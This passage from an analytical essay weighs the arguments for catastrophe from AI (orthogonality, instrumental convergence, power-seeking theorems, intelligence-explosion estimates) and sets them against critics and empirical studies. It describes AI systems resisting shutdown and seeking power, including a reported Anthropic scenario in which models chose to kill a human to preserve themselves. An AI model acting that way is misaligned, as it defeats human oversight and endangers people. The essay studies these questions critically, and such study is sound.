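Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. The book combines strong forms of nearly all the claims. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, that training will almost certainly fail to instil goals that stay compatible with human well-being, and that the systems will persistently pursue whatever strange goals they end up with. The title is conditional, and *Book Review* explains that "it" means superintelligence built under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer mostly agrees but would add "probably" before "dies".

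Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an "easy call" that a superintelligence would defeat us, and a "hard call" how it would do so. Similarly, everyone knows that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human, though nobody can predict its moves. However, we are confident about Stockfish because such programs have a long record of beating people, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Some vagueness about how we would be defeated may be unavoidable. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that any path to extinction that people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But the vagueness leaves critics with fewer details to check.

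### Routes that need fewer of the claims

Catastrophe through misuse requires hardly any of the six claims. Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare destroy the world. Catastrophe would follow if such a recipe exists, an AI finds it, the AI's safeguards fail and somebody uses the recipe. The AI would need no goals of its own. This route needs only greater ability, from claim 1, but it also depends on whether physics allows such recipes, which nobody can answer at present. Nielsen reports that people's intuitions about this differ widely, and that quite a few imaginative scientists find such recipes plausible. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole risk for that reason. He is right that doubts about rogue AI don't rule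 out misuse, but evidence that AI could help someone make a weapon also doesn't support the claims about goals and training.

Other routes to catastrophe don't require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability run much of the economy and many weapons, and competition between them and humans ends in destruction. This scenario still requires the systems to have goals that conflict with ours.

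Humans could also lose influence gradually. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* includes a branch in which superhuman systems slowly come to control the future because their intelligence helps them acquire power and resources. This could happen even if claim 5 is false, because it requires neither concealment nor a single decisive moment. People might even willingly hand over one decision after another because machines decide better and more cheaply. This outcome is a catastrophe if the term covers humanity permanently losing control over its future, but Cappelen and colleagues exclude cases in which AI systems hold political control and still leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

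### How the probabilities combine

A route that requires several steps is less likely than any one of them. If six steps each have an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step convincing and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If 80 per cent is instead the chance of each step considered separately, the chance of all six could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, with 80 being the result if a shared cause made the steps all true or all false together.

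Alternative routes have the opposite effect. Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent, which leaves about a 14 per cent chance that at least one happens. Someone can therefore think each route unlikely and still have good reason to worry.

Soares objects that splitting an argument into steps tends to push the answer down, which he calls the "multi-stage fallacy". People who want to look reasonably uncertain put each step near 50 per cent, so three steps give 1 in 8 and six give 1 in 64, whatever the subject. His own estimate was also lower with more steps, at 69 per cent with six and 77 per cent with a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument. He also shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare,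 a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of surviving is only 22.5 per cent. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a similar concern, that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem biases people towards low estimates.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without one of Soares's three conditions, and that some predictions do need every step. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The number of steps is a problem only if some of them are unnecessary or if people forget to raise the later probabilities when the earlier steps come true. By this standard, Carlsmith's 5 per cent is a fair estimate of one route, given his inputs. He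 says it is a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and it leaves out misuse.

### Is the case just a list of alternatives?

Some readers complain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has no single line of argument. They say it lists possible ways to reach superintelligence and extinction, so refuting one only leads to another. They conclude that no evidence could count against the theory.

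The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejected nearly every part of this complaint. He pointed to Carlsmith's report, whose argument is a chain of premises and fails if any of them is false. He added that evidence can change people's minds even about an unfalsifiable theory unless they are very stubborn, and he didn't think Bostrom was that stubborn. But he conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true.

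Carlsmith's report shows that the case doesn't have to be a list, but some versions are. For those, evidence against one route still counts when the others remain, because it lowers the total risk. Refuting one of the three 5 per cent routes lowers the total from 14 to about 10 per cent, and refuting a second lowers it to 5. Engineers similarly make flying safer by removing the causes of crashes one at a time.

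The complaint is justified against anyone who thinks up a new route after each refutation and keeps the same total, as the creationists did with the australopithecines. Believers can rule this out only by naming their routes in advance and giving each one a share of the total. Carlsmith comes close to doing this. He wrote that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false, and he added only a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit them all. On his 2021 figures, refuting a single premise should have reduced his estimate from 6 or 7 per cent to about 1 or 2.

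## Natural law and explanation: why an AI would seek power

A prediction of something that has never happened needs a natural mechanism. Much of the mechanism in the case for AI catastrophe comes from the orthogonality thesis (claim 2), that intelligence doesn't fix goals, and from instrumental convergence (claim 3), that most goals give a system reason to seek power. Neither claim involves a miracle, so both seem to pass the natural-law criterion easily. The explanation criterion is harder to meet. Ruse's scientist could derive the baseball's dip from known laws and the speed of the throw, but it isn't obvious that anyone can derive a machine's pursuit of power this way.

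### Why intelligence might not fix goals

Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A program that searches for plans needs some way to score them, but the same search method works with any scoring rule. Carlsmith's program that tries to lose at chess could therefore use the same search method as one that tries to win.

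Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine might not act morally, despite the common objection that it would work out what is right and do it. He draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might plan superbly without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

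Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, and adds that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *Arguing orthogonality published form* goes a little further and claims that agents with almost arbitrary goals are physically possible, and that people who can build a machine of human-level intelligence could give it any of a very broad range of goals.

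The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To outdo people at everything, a machine needs general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question their own goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider a foolish goal, while one with only the narrower skill might not be able to defeat us.

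This is a good objection to anyone who confuses the two senses. But Bostrom had already argued that a system can be very powerful without being fully rational, and winning a war or a market seems to depend mostly on prediction and planning. A machine that questions its goals has to judge them by some standard, which may not be ours. Whether a machine could become a superb planner in every field without becoming wise is partly an empirical question, so defining "intelligence" can't settle it.

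Even if the thesis is true, only evidence about training can give a reason to expect a bad goal rather than a good one.

### From a goal to self-protection

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early argument for instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives". He explained the steps of the argument in a short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

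He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Like MIRI's AI with the ball, the robot therefore has reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean less chess. It also has reason to improve its own software, since that would improve every later game. More computing power, energy and matter would help too, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting people to get them.

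Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would come to pursue goals consistently. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending money on each trip and never ending up better off. A system that can examine and rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious about this step, because removing inconsistencies may not be worth the effort for an agent that rarely meets anyone who could exploit them.

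Bostrom's list of convergent means is similar: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He argues that even a modest goal can justify collecting resources without limit. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep building equipment to check the count, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. But this argument holds only if the machine can get the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Bostrom also says that the presence of other powerful agents changes a machine's reasons for pursuing these means in ways that people don't yet fully understand.

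The argument has the form of an explanation because it derives behaviour from a goal and some facts about the situation, and it rules some behaviour out. If it is right, a system that plans for a long-term goal, understands that shutdown would defeat that goal and could easily prevent the shutdown will not let itself be shut down. The creationists' account of animal limbs, by contrast, fitted whatever anatomists found.

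However, the conditions matter. Ordinary chess programs have been far better than people for years, and none has resisted being switched off, because their search covers only positions on the board. To resist, even a highly skilled system must represent itself as something in the world that people can switch off, as Omohundro's robot does.

Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification is reasonable, since aeroplanes also fall unless something holds them up. But believers could use it to explain away every well-behaved system by saying that somebody must have counteracted its drives. They need independent evidence that somebody did, such as a record of what the developers did and a similar system that misbehaves without those measures.

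### A theorem about keeping options open

At first the argument rested on examples like these, and critics suspected that people were projecting human ambition onto machines. Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen built an early mathematical model of the argument in 2015. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the theorem that most later mathematical work builds on. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states, collects a reward in each, and can reach only certain states from where it is. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

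A simplified version of their example shows the idea. An agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay as long as it likes. It is very patient, so only the place where it ends up matters. Suppose the three possible endings are worth 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign those numbers:

| Off | Place A | Place B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
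| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because two of the three endings require it. With 999 places in the room, staying on would be best in 999 of every 1,000 cases. This is true even if the agent has no fear of death or interest in power.

To define "most reward functions" in the theorem, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the branch with more options as favour the other one. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch ends the game but staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even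 though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards, and E is an average over possible goals. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 when it is off, the average of one random number, and 2/3 when it is in the room, the average of the higher of two.

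The result is not true by definition, even though power means the ability to get what one wants. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a counterexample. In one small environment, going north leads to more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of randomly drawn goals. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on how the environment is laid out, and someone has to check whether the real world is laid out in a way that produces it.

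### What the theorem needs before it applies to trained systems

The theorem follows from its definitions, so no experiment could refute it, whereas Boyle's law would be false if gases behaved differently. The theorem can still be part of a scientific explanation, as geometry is in astronomy, but only with an assumption that connects it to real machines.

The argument assumes that training produces systems that act roughly like optimal planners for some goal, and that the goals training produces favour keeping options open about as often as the count of possible goals suggests. The second assumption is less secure. Almost every possible order of a pack of cards is a jumble, yet a new pack comes in perfect order because the factory arranged it. Developers likewise try to shape the goals that training produces, and we can't tell how well they succeed by counting possible goals without studying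 training itself.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They point out that some of the shuffled reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They also suspect, however, that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and they note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture that keeping options open leads to taking resources from others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

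Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that much depends on how the states are counted. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best ending lies in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now go to Dreamland. Thorstad expects defenders to reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike. He has some sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

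The Dreamland objection does not defeat Omohundro's argument, which starts from what a goal requires rather than from the number of states. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't do so in Dreamland or when switched off. The theorem therefore adds less to the case for power-seeking than it seems to, and that case depends on which goals real systems have.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

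Bostrom argues that because power would be useful for most goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a moderate amount. The case for catastrophe requires AI systems that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish this.

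He is right that these claims differ and that evidence for the weakest doesn't establish the strongest. But his bank example works because his other values hold him back. Believers expect some machines to lack such values or give them too little weight, so the disagreement is again about what training produces.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence claim under assumptions generous to its believers. Gallow imagines a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. In a single decision between two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

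Gallow did find that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He found no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

An important weakness of Gallow's model is its assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other, even one that differs by a single grain of sand. Real goals usually treat similar worlds alike. Someone who wants more paperclips wants them in millions of slightly different worlds, and a factory helps in nearly all of them. Gallow replied to criticism of his probabilities by asking which others he should use. That is a fair challenge, because believers who make claims about "most goals" have to say how they are counting. It also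 suggests that random goals are the wrong thing to study, since nobody plans to build a machine by choosing its goals at random.

Philosophers disagree even about the tendency that Gallow confirmed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom had already listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

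### Do language models behave like goal-seekers?

The mechanism requires systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

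error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when a rifle's misaligned sights send every shot to the left. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake each time, and 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

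Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample, which one would not expect from a system with a settled plan to survive.

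Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

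These results count against the idea that greater ability automatically brings more consistent pursuit of a goal. They are weaker evidence against dangerous power-seeking. Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while both bias and variance shrink. If bias² falls from 30 to 4 and variance from 10 to 6, incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent. The tasks also had known right answers, and gaining power would have helped little with them. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train for the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable.

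Averaging repeated attempts can also reduce variance. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. They note that averaging is often impractical in the real world, where a system can't take back an action and try again. But systems that check their work before acting might get some of the same benefit, so today's incoherence is not a law of nature.

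Other experiments seem to show instrumental reasoning directly. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a hypothetical scenario built by the AI company Anthropic, in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that this and the other bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list looks human rather than alien. A model trained on human writing may be repeating what people and fictional robots do when threatened.

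The model's behaviour in this scenario therefore has a serious rival explanation, which weakens it as evidence for claim 3. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling a model that its replacement will pursue the same goal. A model that resists shutdown only as a means to its goal should then mostly stop resisting, while one that is imitating a frightened person may well continue. The behaviour could be dangerous in either case, but only the first result would support the mechanism Omohundro and Bostrom described.

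### Is this theology?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, and they say critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology. They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares build untestable theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", support them with long abstract reasoning, explain their concepts through parables, and conclude that the outcome will be either salvation or extinction. The three don't call the method theological just because they think it is wrong, since they wouldn't call belief in a flat earth theological.

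Such comparisons are old. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected labels that critics had used, including "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific" and "magical thinking". He likened some of those critics to climate change deniers. Laudan's complaint about hollow phrases seems to apply to both sides.

The comparison with theology fails under Overton's natural-law criterion. Creation from nothing depended on a power that suspends natural law, whereas a superintelligence would be a machine that people built, running on chips and electricity, and people could in principle inspect every part of it. Engineers regularly reason about bridges and rockets before anyone builds them, so it is no objection that a superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

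But engineers rely on laws that others have tested on earlier bridges and rockets, and here Barnett and colleagues have a better point. Nobody has comparable laws for the goals of trained machines, so evidence can correct a long argument about them in only a few places. An explanation can also end up treating a natural machine like a god. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might exploit physical phenomena that people haven't discovered. This could be true, but if somebody answers every practical objection by saying that the machine would find a way, the account no longer rules anything out. Believers can avoid this by stating what the machine would need, such as energy, factories or time, and accepting that it would fail without them.

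The complaint about parables applies more to Yudkowsky and Soares's book than to the claim itself. Turner and colleagues make a related argument with definitions and proofs, and the book's use of stories doesn't weaken that argument.

Undefined terms are a more serious problem. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argued in 2025 that general AI is an unscientific myth, and researchers do lack an agreed definition of "general intelligence". Overton made a similar complaint about the creationists' "kinds", which marked a limit to evolution that nobody could locate. "Superintelligence" would deserve the same criticism if believers in AI risk kept moving its boundary, dismissing every well-behaved system as not yet intelligent enough.

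However, the two claims mostly don't need the term. Carlsmith's version refers instead to outperforming the best humans at particular tasks, which people can test one at a time. Turner and colleagues define power exactly, though only within their model. "Goal" is a harder term, because there is no accepted way to determine a language model's goals from its behaviour or its internal workings. Until there is, it will often be unclear whether a given system meets the conditions of claim 3.

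### Verdict on the two claims

The orthogonality thesis meets the natural-law criterion. The explanation criterion barely applies, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and isn't meant to explain an event. The thesis is better regarded as philosophy with some support from engineering, and people who reject it need to explain what would stop a skilled planner from having a bad goal.

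Instrumental convergence also meets the natural-law criterion, and its modest form meets the explanation criterion. If a system plans for a lasting goal, understands that people can switch it off and nothing else holds it back, it follows by ordinary reasoning that the system will resist shutdown. The stronger form, that advanced AI systems will generally seek enough power to disempower humanity, doesn't yet meet the explanation criterion. It is a natural hypothesis, but its derivation lacks a tested account of which goals training produces and how consistently systems pursue them.

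## Testability: how fast AI improves and whether it speeds itself up

Researchers have gathered more measurements relevant to claim 1, that AI will far exceed human ability, than to any other part of the case for catastrophe. AI could overtake people through steady progress or through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. These two routes need separate tests, because steady progress wouldn't show that an explosion is coming, and AI could still pass human level without one.

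### From Good's argument to an equation

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". He also thought that somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century, a testable prediction that turned out to be false.

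Good's argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. If improvements get harder faster than machines get better at finding them, progress will slow down even when machines do all the work. A simple growth model expresses this with one number, r:

S = R^r.

R is all the research done so far, and S is how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research each month. R therefore grows at a rate proportional to S, which is R^r, so each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

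| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10 years | 256-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years | 4,096-fold |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows without stopping if r is below 1. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall, and the dispute is about how much the software improves before then.

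We can also use the equation to work out what evidence to look for. If cumulative research quadruples and efficiency only doubles, r is 0.5. If AI takes over the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency then takes longer than the last, r is below 1. If AI increases the amount of research several times but the resulting systems improve no faster, either r is low or something else is holding research back.

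### How fast AI is improving

A single test is a poor guide to long-term progress, because AI models soon get nearly everything right and their scores stop rising. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability rating and each test a difficulty rating, and used the gap between the two to predict the score. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. On this scale, the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

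The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and the models have improved two to three times as fast as others. This counts against sceptics who expected progress to stall. It isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, because human researchers could have produced the same jump by finding a better method.

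Ho and colleagues also simulated sudden accelerations to test whether their method could detect them. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. An alarm is therefore at most about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely when there is a real acceleration as when there is none. They recommend combining the method with other evidence.

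### What r might be

To estimate r, researchers have to separate the effects of better software from those of greater computing power. Ho and colleagues did this with three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in each family share a training method but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computing power adds. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate is fourfold with LLaMA 2 but twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

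This uncertainty greatly affects the estimate of r. If, for illustration, research effort quadruples every year, r is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of 4. A sixfold gain gives an r of 1.3, but the LLaMA 2 figure gives exactly 1, the LLaMA 3.1 figure gives 2.2, and the full range runs from 0 to 2.8. We can't tell from these measurements alone whether to expect an explosion.

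MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power. Such models often come from companies that are catching up and can copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' answers, so the estimate is a poor guide to how fast the leaders could advance.

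*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) later used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. So even researchers who take an explosion seriously allow a good chance that r is below 1.

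Critics think the usual estimates of r are too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale but 4 times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Companies have been making their training runs larger, so part of what looks like better software is the effect of more computing power. During a software explosion the number of chips would hardly grow, so this gain would mostly disappear.

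Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small. Companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one, and the scale of training doesn't grow enormously in between. In his example, the yearly gain falls from about threefold to 2.5-fold. A company could check this by training a model with this year's algorithms and last year's computing power, and Davidson wants companies to publish such data.

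Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the best available, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If models improved this much without enormous training runs, scale probably explains only part of the gain. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

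### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up its own development. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team examined the scores of released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

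Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. This falls short of Ruse's ideal of public, repeatable work, which is a good reason to put less weight on METR's 80 per cent.

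A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's progress sped up once, roughly doubling in speed: OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to AI doing the research, since the AI of 2024 wasn't good enough.

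METR partly agrees, because it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. They disagree mainly about what keeps the pace high now. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new speed. If AI is responsible, progress should get faster as better models take over more of the work. But a steady pace wouldn't show which explanation is right, because AI's growing contribution might just offset the problems getting harder.

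A controlled trial would be better evidence. METR ran one in early 2025, giving experienced programmers tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

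Anthropic's staff estimate that AI now multiplies their work about twelvefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar number by calculating how much research labour must increase to double the overall pace of AI progress. Training compute contributes to that progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about ten. The agreement with the staff's estimate is encouraging, but Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the point in dispute.

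The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate relies on METR's investigation, so it isn't independent support. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters brought their dates forward. Their surprise is evidence of faster automation if METR is right, but it also counts against the model they had been using to predict automation.

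Evidence from outside Anthropic is thinner. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in spring 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. The increase suggests that AI is helping programmers, but it doesn't show how much faster AI research goes, since researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for results.

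### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, who proposed the Dreamland example, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in the singularity haven't given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Their claim requires progress to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people.

One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, already accounts for these diminishing returns. Over the roughly four decades they studied, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little more than 4 times, so r was nearly 5. If chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would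 have accelerated dramatically despite the diminishing returns. Software may have a much lower r, but we would have to measure it to know.

Thorstad also points out that transistors can't shrink indefinitely and that factories and electricity cost a great deal. These limits mainly affect hardware, whereas a software explosion would make better use of existing chips. But software has limits too, because any task requires some minimum amount of computation, though nobody knows how close AI is to that minimum.

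He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength. Ho and colleagues likewise found that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. On their central figures, the 4,096-fold gain in the table above would add about 1.4 units of capability, only a third more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An r of 1.2 could therefore produce an explosion in efficiency but a less dramatic increase in intelligence.

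How dramatic it would be depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people need for them. On that scale, the same 1.4 units would make the tasks about 170 times as long. An explosion depends on how much extra research a gain in capability produces, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a moderate gain has recently produced a lot. This answers Thorstad's objection for AI that is still approaching the best human researchers. It is little evidence about AI that has surpassed them, since we can't measure a task by how long people take if no person can do it.

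### Computing power and experiments

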